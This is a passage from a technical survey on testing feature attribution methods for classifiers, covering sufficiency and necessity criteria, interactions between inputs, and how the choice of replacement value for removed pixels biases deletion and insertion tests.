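Keeping only the top-ranked inputs can raise the output above its original value. In the film review "The plot is thin but the acting shines", the word "thin" helped keep the classifier's positive probability down to 0.9. With "shines" alone, the probability might rise to 0.97, giving a sufficiency score of −0.07.

Common scores treat such an excess in incompatible ways. The table compares three restricted outputs for a two-class model with a full output of 0.6.

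| Score | Restricted output 0.4 | Restricted output 0.6 | Restricted output 0.9 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sufficient input subset with τ = 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.6 and 0.9 tie |
| Absolute difference (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.6 |

Anyone who reads sufficiency as "lower is better" prefers 0.9 to an exact reproduction. The preservation game and the insertion curve also favour a high probability over a matching one. When Carter and colleagues score the sentences that people selected from the beer reviews, they reverse the sign of the difference used by DeYoung and colleagues, so an excess is positive. Averaging can also hide mismatches, because a sufficiency of −0.3 for one prediction and +0.3 for another average to zero, the same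 as two perfect reproductions. To measure reproduction, an experimenter should therefore take the absolute difference for each prediction before averaging.

DeYoung and colleagues report negative averaged sufficiency scores on the medical articles, −0.138 for the gradient method and −0.128 for LIME. Random rankings also scored below zero, at −0.026, so part of these negative scores may come from shortening the text and not from a good choice of words.

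### Image classifiers that need only a few pixels

If a small set of inputs passes the retaining criterion but makes no sense to people, the problem may lie in either the model or the test. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found such sets on a large scale using CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

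They ranked the pixels of every image by backward selection, with the pixels removed last ranked highest. For ImageNet, where the original procedure would need about 4 billion runs of the network per image, they used gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time. They then kept the top 5% of pixels in CIFAR-10 images and the top 10% in ImageNet images, and set the rest to zero, which was the average colour after the usual rescaling. As a control, they kept the same number of random pixels. They also trained new networks on the reduced images alone. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

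| Network | Original, full images | Original, selected pixels | Original, random pixels | New, selected pixels | New, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

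On CIFAR-10, about 51 of 1,024 pixels were enough for the original networks to be as accurate as on full images and slightly more confident (average sufficiency was −0.035 for ResNet20, −0.016 for ResNet18 and −0.012 for VGG16). Four people shown 100 of the reduced images classified only 19.2% correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. With half the pixels, they classified only 68.2% correctly. The ImageNet results are less uniform. Inception v3 lost little accuracy, but ResNet50 lost 31 percentage points, and its accuracy was still 68.4% with 20% of the pixels.

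Inception v3's sufficient subsets often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they consisted of sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful content. They blame the models and the datasets. In their view, a faithful method should return nonsensical pixels for such a model, because sensible ones would mislead its users.

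People cannot recognise the pixels, but this concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness, so it is not an objection to the test. The networks are also at fault, because they became more certain when 95% of an image was removed, which should usually make a classifier less certain.

It is less clear that the networks rely on the same pixels when given the whole image. For each CIFAR-10 image, backward selection runs the network about 525,000 times and keeps the pixels that maintain its confidence, so it could find combinations that work only against a blank background. One result suggests this happens. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified them with 25.8% accuracy. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a search did not select the random pixels. A stricter control would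 run the same search for a wrong class. If it could also find 5% of a cat photograph that the network confidently classifies as a truck, passing the test would be little evidence of why the network classified the full photograph as a cat.

Carter and colleagues mainly reply that new networks learned to classify from the selected pixels, so the pixels must carry real information about the classes. But the original network chose those pixels to support the class it had predicted from the full image, and on CIFAR-10 that prediction was correct more than 92% of the time. The selection itself may therefore have revealed the class to the new networks. Training on random pixels avoids this problem, and accuracy still reached 50 to 54% on CIFAR-10 and up to 64.5% on ImageNet. A small share of the pixels does carry a lot of information, though the original networks could hardly use it when the pixels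 were random.

The networks' mistakes provide better evidence of a link with ordinary images. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold, even though the networks were less confident on them, which would normally make the subsets larger. The size of a subset is therefore related to how the network handles the full image, though the network may not have relied on those exact pixels there.

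The experiments thus reveal a flaw in the networks, which were confident on almost no evidence. They don't undermine the retaining criterion as a measure of sufficiency, because the selected pixels were enough for the network used to select them. But they show that it is a mistake to treat a sufficient set as the set that the model used.

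## When the two criteria disagree: redundant, jointly needed and opposing inputs

Retaining a set of inputs and replacing the rest is the same operation as excluding the rest, provided that both tests use the same replacement values. In the four-input model 3a + 2b + c + 0d, for example, retaining a and b gives the same output, 5, as excluding c and d. The two criteria still differ because, for a given k, they run the model on different inputs. At k = 2, a correct ranking has a and b at the top, so the retaining criterion runs the model on a and b alone, while the excluding criterion runs it on c and d alone.

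The condition about replacement values often fails in practice. Petsiuk and colleagues use zeros for the deletion curve and blur for the insertion curve, so a disagreement between the two curves may come partly from the different replacement values.

### Removing from the top and from the bottom

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) describes the two usual orders for removing ranked inputs, most relevant first and least relevant first. The first order produces the deletion curve, and the second produces the insertion curve in reverse. When the least relevant inputs are removed first, the output should stay close to its original value for as long as possible.

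For a model that only adds up separate effects, the deletion and insertion curves determine each other. Removing a set of inputs lowers the output by as much as adding the same set to an empty input raises it, so the areas under the two curves sum to f(x) + f(r). In the four-input model, the correct order has a deletion area of 1.75 and an insertion area of 4.25, which sum to 6. A ranking that beats another on deletion therefore beats it on insertion by the same margin. One ranking can be better on deletion and another better on insertion only if the inputs interact.

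### "Or" and "and"

Suppose inputs a and b both equal 1, and 0 is a neutral value for each. One model outputs 1 if a or b is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are.

| Inputs | Output of "a or b" | Output of "a and b" |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1 | 1 |
| a excluded | 1 | 0 |
| Only a retained | 1 | 0 |
| Both excluded | 0 | 0 |

With "or", removing a changes nothing because b alone gives the same output, and keeping only a also reproduces the output, so a is sufficient but not necessary. With "and", removing a changes the output, but keeping only a doesn't reproduce it, so a is necessary but not sufficient.

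The Shapley value of each input is one half in both models. With "or", a adds 1 to the output if it enters before b and 0 if it enters after, and with "and" the reverse is true. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether a is enough for the prediction or useless without b. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with trained networks. On datasets built from "and" and "or" rules, no attribution method captured all the information needed for the classification in every scenario.

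With "and", the scores can't add up correctly either. Excluding a, b or both lowers the output by 1, but scores of 1 for a and 1 for b sum to 2. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves lower bounds on this kind of error for functions that multiply inputs together. In its calculations, the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Scoring groups of inputs can remove the error, here by giving a and b a single joint score of 1.

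A ranking contains less information than a set of scores, but a single ranking still can't always satisfy both criteria. For example, f = 3(a or b) + 2c outputs 5 when all three inputs equal 1. Keeping only a or only b gives 3, while keeping only c gives 2, so a or b should rank first by the keeping criterion. Removing c lowers the output to 3, while removing a or b alone changes nothing, so c should rank first by the removal criterion.

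The Shapley values are 1.5 for a, 1.5 for b and 2 for c. The table shows how this ranking performs, with a placed ahead of b to break the tie. Averages for random sets are in brackets.

| k | Top-k set | Drop when excluded | Output when retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 2 (0.67) | 2 (2.67) |
| 2 | c and a | 2 (2.33) | 5 (4.33) |

At k = 1, the ranking beats random sets on exclusion and loses to them on retention, and at k = 2 these results reverse. An experimenter who ran only one test at one k could report either success or failure for the same ranking.

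### The best patches to insert and to delete

The same thing happens with photographs. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, measure how two image patches work together by

I(a, b) = f({a, b}) − f({a}) − f({b}) + f(∅),

where the brackets list the patches that the model can see and ∅ means none. The interaction is −1 for "or", where the inputs duplicate each other, and +1 for "and", where they need each other.

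Sumiyasu and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and order them separately for each test. For insertion, they start with an empty image and repeatedly add the patch that raises the model's confidence most, given the patches already there. For deletion, they start with the full image and repeatedly remove the patch that lowers confidence most, given the patches already missing. They tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly. A vision transformer processes an image as a list of patches, so they could drop the hidden patches instead of replacing their pixels.

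With 4% of the patches visible, accuracy was 90% for the insertion order, 25% for patches chosen by Shapley values and 2% for Grad-CAM. Hiding 10% of the patches left accuracy at 16% in the deletion order and about 79% in Grad-CAM's order. As with backward selection, part of this lead comes from the procedure's design. The procedure also uses a different order for each test, while the other methods use one order for both.

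The more informative result is that the orders pick different patches. For a duck on the sea, the insertion order includes patches of sea as well as duck, while deletion orders concentrate on the duck. A possible explanation comes from the three-input model above, if a and b are two patches of duck that carry much the same information and c is a patch of sea. The best pair to keep is one patch of duck and the patch of sea, which gives the full output of 5. The best pair to remove is both patches of duck, because leaving either one would preserve that part of the evidence.

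### Necessary and sufficient sets

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives formal definitions for sets of any size. Let f_S be the model's average output when it keeps the set S and draws the other inputs from a chosen distribution, and let ε be the allowed error. Then S is

- ε-sufficient if |f(x) − f_S| ≤ ε, and
- ε-necessary if |f_R − f_∅| ≤ ε, where R is everything outside S and f_∅ is the average output with nothing kept.

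This kind of necessity is stricter than the excluding criterion, because removing the set must bring the output down to its empty-input level. In the four-input model, a and b pass the excluding criterion, but removing them lowers the output only to 1, so they are not necessary for any ε below 1.

Sufficient and necessary sets must overlap under fairly mild conditions. Suppose S remains sufficient whatever inputs are added to it, N is necessary, and the two share no inputs. The inputs outside N then include all of S, so keeping only those inputs must give an output within ε of f(x). But because N is necessary, the same output must also be within ε of f_∅. This is impossible if f(x) and f_∅ are more than 2ε apart.

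A sufficient set and a necessary set can overlap and still give very different explanations. The paper reports searches for both kinds of set in brain scans that a classifier had labelled as showing a haemorrhage. In the scans shown, the sufficient set covered one or two haemorrhages but never all, while the necessary set covered at least part of every one. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set could overlook bleeding that supported the same prediction.

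Masking a necessary set does not always make the classifier predict a healthy brain. In one scan, masking all the haemorrhages brought the output down to about 0.64, the same as the classifier's output for the average image, because the classifier leans towards "haemorrhage" even when none of the scan is kept.

On 20 of these scans, many established attribution methods found small sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones. These methods would have looked better if they had been evaluated on the retaining criterion alone.

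In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in language models. They had eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models make decisions and name the three factors that had most influenced each decision. These are the models' own explanations, not attributions, but the same two criteria apply. Pawar and colleagues measured each factor's necessity by changing only that factor, and its sufficiency by keeping only that factor. Depending on the model, the rank correlation between the two resulting orders was only 0.18 to 0.35 for matching clients with financial advisers, compared with 0.38 to 0.87 for rating the risk of prompts.

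Part of the disagreement may come from the replacement values. In the adviser task, the necessity test replaces a field's value with the most different alternative, but the sufficiency test marks the other 17 fields as unknown. In the prompt task, both tests delete text, and the two rankings agree more.

### Inputs that count against the prediction

Some inputs lower the score of the predicted class. A signed ranking puts them last, but an absolute ranking, which ignores the minus sign, may put them near the top. In the film review, "thin" had an attribution score of −0.2, so it comes last in the signed ranking and second in the absolute one.

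For example, the model f = 3a + b − 2c outputs 2 when all inputs equal 1. With k = 2, ranking by signed attribution selects a and b, while ranking by absolute attribution selects a and c.

| Top set | Output when excluded | Drop | Output when retained | Distance from full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (signed) | −2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| a and c (absolute) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all pairs | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |

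The signed ranking scores better on the excluding criterion. The absolute ranking does worse than chance, although it correctly places c above b in size of effect, because removing c raises the output and offsets most of the drop from removing a. If the retaining criterion measures closeness to the original output, the absolute ranking scores better, and the signed ranking does no better than chance. If a higher retained output counts as better, the signed ranking again scores better. The two criteria can therefore disagree even when the inputs don't interact.

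A signed ranking suits users who want to find the evidence for the class, while an absolute ranking suits those who want to find the inputs that moved the output in either direction, including evidence against the class that other inputs outweighed. These results apply to the original model. A retrained model could learn to treat c as evidence for the class.

When a classifier has several classes, evidence against one class is often evidence for another. Given a photograph of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat, the classifier chose "bull mastiff". To find the patches that supported "tiger cat", Sumiyasu and colleagues first removed patches that supported the dog and counted against the cat.

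### Soundness and completeness

An attribution can score inputs that the model doesn't use, or miss inputs that it does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, propose a separate measure for each error. Soundness is the share of the total attribution score that falls on inputs the model uses. Completeness is the share of the model's predictive information carried by the inputs with a score above zero. If a model relies equally on a and b, and an attribution gives 0.6 to a, 0 to b and 0.4 to an unused input, its soundness is 0.6 and its completeness is 0.5. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) uses "completeness" for a different property, that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as they do in integrated gradients.

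Nobody knows in advance which inputs a trained model uses, so Li and colleagues estimate both measures from its accuracy on a dataset:

- For soundness, they add inputs in batches, highest scores first, until accuracy reaches a set level. Batches that barely raise accuracy count as unused, and soundness is the share of the added score that belongs to the other batches.
- For completeness, they remove every input whose score exceeds a threshold and record the fall in accuracy. A larger fall means higher completeness.

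These procedures resemble the retaining and excluding criteria, but they also use the sizes of the scores, which a deletion curve ignores. To test whether their measures detect differences in size, Li and colleagues altered attribution maps in ways that changed the scores a lot and the order very little. The curves for the original and altered maps were at least 0.50 apart on average for completeness and 0.18 for soundness, but only 0.02 for deletion. The new measures therefore respond to the sizes of the scores, but this test doesn't show whether they reward the right sizes.

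Interactions remain a problem for soundness. Suppose the model computes *a* AND *b*, both inputs equal 1 in every example, and the correct output is always 1. Adding *a* first doesn't raise accuracy, so *a* counts as unused. Adding *b* then raises accuracy from 0 to 1. An attribution that correctly gives each input one half therefore gets a soundness of only one half. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an input's contribution can depend on which others are present, and they add inputs in batches partly for this reason. That solves the problem only if *a* and *b* fall in the same batch. Their definitions also assume no negative scores, so they don't cover opposing inputs.

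No method in their comparison was best on both measures. Extremal perturbation, which searches for a smooth mask over the most influential region, did well on completeness, and Grad-CAM did well on soundness. Li and colleagues recommend prioritizing completeness in clinical medicine, where missing a relevant input is harmful, and soundness in applications where a false lead would do more harm.

### Reporting both tests or choosing one

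The main argument for reporting both tests is that either one alone can reject a correct ranking. Together, the results can also suggest why a set fails one of the tests. If a top-k set passes the retaining criterion but fails the excluding one, the inputs outside it probably duplicate its information. If it passes only the excluding criterion, the model probably needs inputs outside the set as well. Reporting both also prevents researchers from publishing only the test that favours their method.

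A disagreement between the two criteria may come from the test and not from the model. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compared four variants of integrated gradients on networks retrained on the altered images. With a fixed replacement value, the SmoothGrad variant was the best of the four when the least relevant pixels were replaced first and the worst when the most relevant were replaced first. The replacement method caused this reversal, since both orders ranked the four variants identically when the experimenters instead estimated missing pixels from their neighbours and added noise.

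A good test need not give the same ranking in both orders. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that disagreement is justified when high-ranked and low-ranked inputs share information. The "or" model supports this, because the two criteria disagree on it even though zero is a neutral value. Scores that merge the two orders, such as the symmetric relevance gain, can hide such disagreement.

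The argument for choosing one test is that users usually have a particular question. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debts or missed payments, and an applicant has both. The high debts alone are enough for a refusal, so they pass the retaining criterion. But if the applicant pays them off, the lender will still refuse the application for the missed payments, and only the excluding criterion would reveal this. An applicant who wants advice on what to change therefore needs the excluding criterion, while someone who wants a short extract that supports the same decision needs the retaining criterion.

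One set can meet both criteria, but it may have to be larger. In the brain scans, the combined set was nearly identical to the necessary set, so it covered more than the sufficient set did. An evaluator with a specific use in mind should choose the main criterion before seeing any results and report the other alongside it. If the evaluator is comparing attribution methods in general and doesn't know what question they will eventually be used to answer, both results should be reported separately.

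## What a neutral value would have to be, and why images only seem to supply one

In the worked examples so far, zero was neutral by assumption. For a real classifier, an experimenter has to find a neutral value, and it would have to meet four demands:

- It carries no information about the original input.
- It favours no output, so a classifier that sees nothing else finds every class about equally likely.
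- It keeps the altered input within the training distribution, the range of inputs that the model learned from.
- The experimenter did not choose it to suit one of the attribution methods under test.

A filling that meets one demand can fail another. The surest way to keep an altered photograph realistic is to fill the gap with whatever was probably there, but that filling carries information about the original. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a generative model that fills a gap in a snowy background with more snow. Pixels from an unrelated photograph avoid this problem, but they push the classifier towards whatever that photograph shows, as *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) points out. A filling that favours no class is itself unusual, because classifiers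 learn from photographs that nearly always show something with a label.

### A model with two pixels

The requirement about attribution methods is hard to meet with any fixed value, even in a simple model. Let f = 2a + b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. At a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the output is 1.3. Replacing a with the value r lowers the output by 2(0.2 − r), and replacing b with r lowers it by 0.9 − r.

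| Replacement value | Drop from replacing a | Drop from replacing b | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.4 | 0.9 | b |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | b |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | −0.6 | 0.4 | a |
| 0.9 | −1.4 | 0 | a |
| 1 (white) | −1.6 | −0.1 | a |

Pixel b ranks higher when the neutral value is black (0.9 against 0.4), but pixel a ranks higher when it is white (1.6 against 0.1 in absolute value). The ranking switches at about 0.43, so two similar greys, 0.42 and 0.45, give opposite rankings. All the rows are correct, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

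These rankings go by the size of the effect. If the experimenter counts only drops, as the excluding criterion usually does, b comes first in every row, but that agreement is peculiar to this input. At a = 0.6, a would rank first with black, because replacing a would lower the output by 1.2 and replacing b would lower it by 0.9. With white, b would rank first, because replacing b would raise the output by only 0.1 and replacing a would raise it by 0.8.

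For a linear model, integrated gradients with the reference input r gives exactly the scores in the table. A test that replaces pixels with a fixed value, such as black or white, therefore agrees perfectly with integrated gradients that starts from the same value, so every fixed value favours some method. The experimenter can still avoid favouritism by choosing the value before seeing any results, and for some reason other than its use in one of the methods.

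### The black-dog problem

Replacing a pixel that already has the replacement value can't change the result, however large the pixel's weight. In the table, replacing a with 0.2 does nothing, although a has twice the weight of b. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that replacing pixels with black favours bright pixels, and that explanations that do well on such a test often leave out important dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog. If a classifier recognises a black dog by its coat, painting the coat black hardly changes the picture. A correct ranking would then fail the excluding criterion, and a ranking that put the bright grass first might pass it.

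Attribution methods have the same blind spot. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a killer whale that the Inception V4 network classified correctly. With a black reference input, the method did not highlight the black parts of the whale. A reference input of another colour only moves the blind spot to objects of that colour. The original paper on integrated gradients accepted this as part of what a reference input means, since a method should not give credit to something that is missing, but the black parts of the whale are present in the photograph.

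Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternatives, each with a weakness. One gives every pixel the value furthest from its own, which removes the blind spot, but the result still contains a lot of information about the original, like a photographic negative. Blurring hides pixels that resemble their neighbours, so the blind spot covers smooth surfaces instead of the black dog. With random noise, some replacement pixels are close to the originals by chance, which leaves random gaps in the map.

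The blind spot is most harmful when the attribution method and the test share it. If integrated gradients starts from black and the test also replaces pixels with black, the method assigns no importance to the black dog, and this omission doesn't lower its test score. Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs that sharing a neutral value gives a method an advantage when they removed top-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Integrated gradients with a blurred reference input did especially well when the test also replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones.

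Blücher and colleagues measured how much Shapley values gain from filling gaps the same way as the test, which used the surrounding pixels. Their score is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for the best possible one. Shapley values scored 0.47 when they filled gaps as the test did and 0.40 when they used the average colour of the dataset. The best method of any other kind, layer-wise relevance propagation, scored 0.35. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even the mismatched version beat the other methods. But it led by only 0.05, and the mismatch had lowered the score by 0.07. If a method's replacement value matches the test's, a lead of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that the method is better.

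### Empty to people but not to a model

People see a black rectangle on a photograph as something covering the picture, and they ignore it. A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier when researchers devised these tests, slides small filters over the whole image and has no way to represent missing pixels. It processes the rectangle as part of the picture, with a colour, a shape and four sharp edges.

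Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how much this can matter in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. (This is a different Jain from the one behind FRESH.) They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out the squares one by one. As they blacked out more squares, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For a photograph of a flatworm with random squares blacked out, the network predicted "crossword puzzle", which black squares on a grid resemble. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first.

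Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, and it can make the excluding criterion useless. They removed the top-ranked squares from photographs according to four rankings: the LIME ranking for the ResNet-50 itself, LIME rankings for two other networks, and a random ranking. The ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate under all four. Without the random control, the LIME ranking would have seemed to pass. It is hard to tell whether that ranking was wrong or the test was too crude to confirm it, because LIME also blacks out squares to compute its scores. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different replacement colours, the top-k sets agreed with one another only slightly more than random sets did.

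Replacing black with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias but still disturbed the network. It also failed to remove the information, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs that they had blurred entirely.

The effect of a blank patch also depends on how the network was trained, so nobody can tell how much a grey patch will affect a network just by looking at the patch. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks. The standard one quickly lost confidence in the correct class as plain patches covered the image. The other, trained with many artificial alterations of the photographs, stayed confident even when much of the image was covered.

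### Out-of-distribution inputs

A photograph with grey patches is an out-of-distribution input for most classifiers, because their training data contained nothing like it. When the output falls on such an image, the model may have lost information it was using, or it may be responding to how unusual the image is. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* tries to separate these two causes, because only the first is evidence about the attribution.

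The model gives a definite output for every image, however strange, so the result of these tests is a fact about the model. But users want to know what the model relies on when given an ordinary photograph, and its output for a checkerboard of grey patches may have little to do with that. Sturmfels and colleagues add that integrated gradients has the same problem, since it runs the model on blends of the reference input and the photograph, which are also unlike the training data. Anyone who rejects the tests for this reason should also be wary of many of the methods they are meant to test.

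### Eleven ways to replace a pixel

Picard and colleagues compared replacement rules on a larger scale. They used two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer, and more than 20,000 attribution maps in total. For the ResNet, they ran the deletion test on over 2,000 photographs with more than 15 attribution methods. Their 11 rules were:

- four plain fillings: zero, the average colour of the dataset, its median colour, and a random colour
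- the average colour of the photograph itself
- two kinds of random noise, uniform and normal
- pixels shuffled across the whole image, or only within a small area
- two fillings that scramble the image's spatial frequencies, either their strengths (magnitudes) or their positions (phases).

The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the rule, for both the ResNet and the vision transformer. A researcher who wanted a particular method to win could often have found a rule that favoured it. Blücher and colleagues report a deletion test of three methods in which integrated gradients came first when the filling was pixels from random training photographs, and last when the filling was generated.

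Picard and colleagues also gave the ResNet images containing only the filling. It predicted some class with high confidence for most of the eight fillings. These fillings therefore favour an output, and a deletion curve that ends on one of them finishes with evidence for an unrelated class.

Picard and colleagues tested whether any rule met the other demands by taking two measurements as more of the image was filled in. They measured lost information by the fall in the network's raw class scores, and strangeness by the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the most similar training image. The rules that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data, and none of the 11 did well on both measures.

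The trade-off is plausible, but the two measures overlap. A network may give low class scores to an image because the image is strange, even if the information is still there. Blücher and colleagues replace random patches, measure how much of the original class's probability remains, and treat a high value as a sign that the filling is reliable. Picard and colleagues treat nearly the same result as a sign that the filling is ineffective. Either interpretation can be right, because the output may stay high when the network works well with missing patches or when the filling still contains information about what was there. Blücher and colleagues' score does show how much the choice of filling matters. Changing the filling moved the score by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for changing the number of patches and 0.055 for changing the network.

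### Two propositions about linear models, one with a wrong sign

Picard and colleagues also argue mathematically that the replacement rule determines which attribution method scores best. For linear models, they look for the removal order that minimizes the area under the deletion curve.

Their first proposition concerns replacement with zero. Removing input i then lowers the output by its weight times its value, w_i x_i, so the best order starts with the largest w_i x_i. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients from a zero reference input all produce that order. The proof drops a minus sign, but the conclusion is correct. In the two-pixel model, removing b first gives outputs of 1.3, 0.4 and 0, and removing a first gives 1.3, 0.9 and 0, so the best order starts with b.

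The other proposition states that when random noise between 0 and 1 is added to an input, the gradient method and SmoothGrad, which rank inputs by their weights alone, are optimal. This has the sign wrong. The noise raises input i by one half on average, which changes the output by an average of w_i/2. The area is therefore smallest when the experimenter starts with the smallest weight, which is the reverse of the gradient ranking. In the two-pixel model, altering b first gives average outputs of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.8, while following the gradient ranking and altering a first gives 1.3, 2.3 and 2.8.

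The proposition would hold if the noise lowered the inputs, or if the test rewarded a large change in either direction and all the weights were positive. Even without these conditions, the best order depends on the weights alone when the test adds noise, and on weights times values when it uses zeros. That is enough to support Picard and colleagues' general claim that different rules favour different methods.

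The result also doesn't carry over directly to their experiments, where uniform noise replaces the pixel instead of being added to it. In a linear model, this replacement has the same average effect as setting the pixel to mid-grey, so the best order follows w_i(x_i − 0.5). Integrated gradients with a grey reference input would therefore perform best, not the gradient method.

### Why retaining inputs does not avoid the problem

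On the ResNet, the methods' insertion ranking changed much less between replacement rules than their deletion ranking did. The theory gives no reason, however, to expect the retaining criterion to avoid the need for a neutral value, because for linear models the same methods are optimal on both the insertion and deletion curves.

Picard and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. The exact share depends on the threshold for calling an image out-of-distribution, but the difference follows from the shapes of the curves. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early, so most of its area comes from lightly altered images. It also makes the insertion curve rise early, so much of that curve's area comes from images still mostly filled with the neutral value,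 and that share grows as the ranking improves.

Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion rewards whichever method makes the image resemble the model's training data again in the fewest steps. The same methods might be fastest from any starting canvas, which would explain the stable ranking. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less stable on the vision transformer. But if they are right, agreement between canvases doesn't show that insertion measures faithfulness.

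The same problem affects any retaining test with a small top-k set. When Carter and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels in small photographs, the replacement value made up the other 95% of the input, so the choice of value mattered more than it would in an excluding test that replaces 5%. An experimenter can avoid this problem only by shortening the input or training a new predictor, and either change means testing something different.

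### A replacement image for each model

If what counts as empty depends on the network, one solution is to ask for an image that is empty to that network. Picard and colleagues search for an image that produces only zeros in the network's penultimate layer, so that the final layer has no features from which to compute class scores. They borrow the search from feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until it has a chosen effect inside a network. To keep the result from looking too artificial, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases:

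φ* = arg min ‖g(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖².

Here r stands for the fixed frequency strengths, φ for the phases, F⁻¹ for the step that turns frequencies back into an image, and g for the network up to its penultimate layer. The search gave very different images for nine networks. On the ResNet, the new filling removed information more effectively than the 11 ordinary rules while staying closer to the training data.

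This is the most principled replacement value for images among those considered here, but it doesn't meet all four demands:

- The search can stop at an image that does not quite produce zeros, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.
- Even with exact zeros, the final layer adds a fixed constant to each class score. If these constants differ, the empty image still favours some classes.
- The search makes the whole image empty, but a test fills only part of a photograph. Nothing guarantees that half a photograph and half a filling produce the same result as half a photograph alone, and the border between them is still unnatural.
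- Each network needs its own filling, so scores for two networks no longer come from the same test.

Picard and colleagues judge the filling by the trade-off between information and strangeness. It would be stronger evidence if tests that use the filling favoured attributions known to be correct, for instance on networks with hand-set weights, but they don't check this.

### Combining the two curves

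Blücher and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary replacement values and changing the score. Their symmetric relevance gain is the insertion score minus the deletion score, with the same replacement values used in both tests.

The subtraction removes the random control's score, which depends heavily on the filling. Suppose that with a harsh filling, random removal leaves an area of 0.2 out of a possible 1. A ranking can then beat random order by at most 0.2 on deletion and 0.8 on insertion. With a gentle filling that leaves 0.7, these limits become 0.7 and 0.3. Each test separates good methods from bad ones only when its limit is large enough, but the two limits always add up to 1.

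Blücher and colleagues checked the score on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 40 versions of the test that combined five fillings, four patch sizes and two ResNet50 networks. Removing the most influential patches first gave 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least influential first gave 23. The combined score gave seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking.

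Picard and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 attribution methods and ten fillings on a ResNet50V2, and found the combined score as unstable as deletion and insertion were separately. They think the results differ because Blücher and colleagues' fillings all remove too little information. That may be so, but the two experiments also differ in the number of methods. Twelve methods allow many more possible rankings, and two methods with almost equal scores can change places for trivial reasons. Picard and colleagues don't report how large the score differences behind the ranking changes were. Their result is still enough to reject the claim that the combined score works with any filling.

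Even a stable score could still be wrong. If filling with black hides the importance of black dogs in both curves, subtracting one curve from the other doesn't recover it.

### Vision transformers, which can leave patches out

Jain and colleagues used vision transformers and dropped the hidden patches instead of filling them in, as Sumiyasu and colleagues later did. The remaining patches keep the labels that give their positions in the image.

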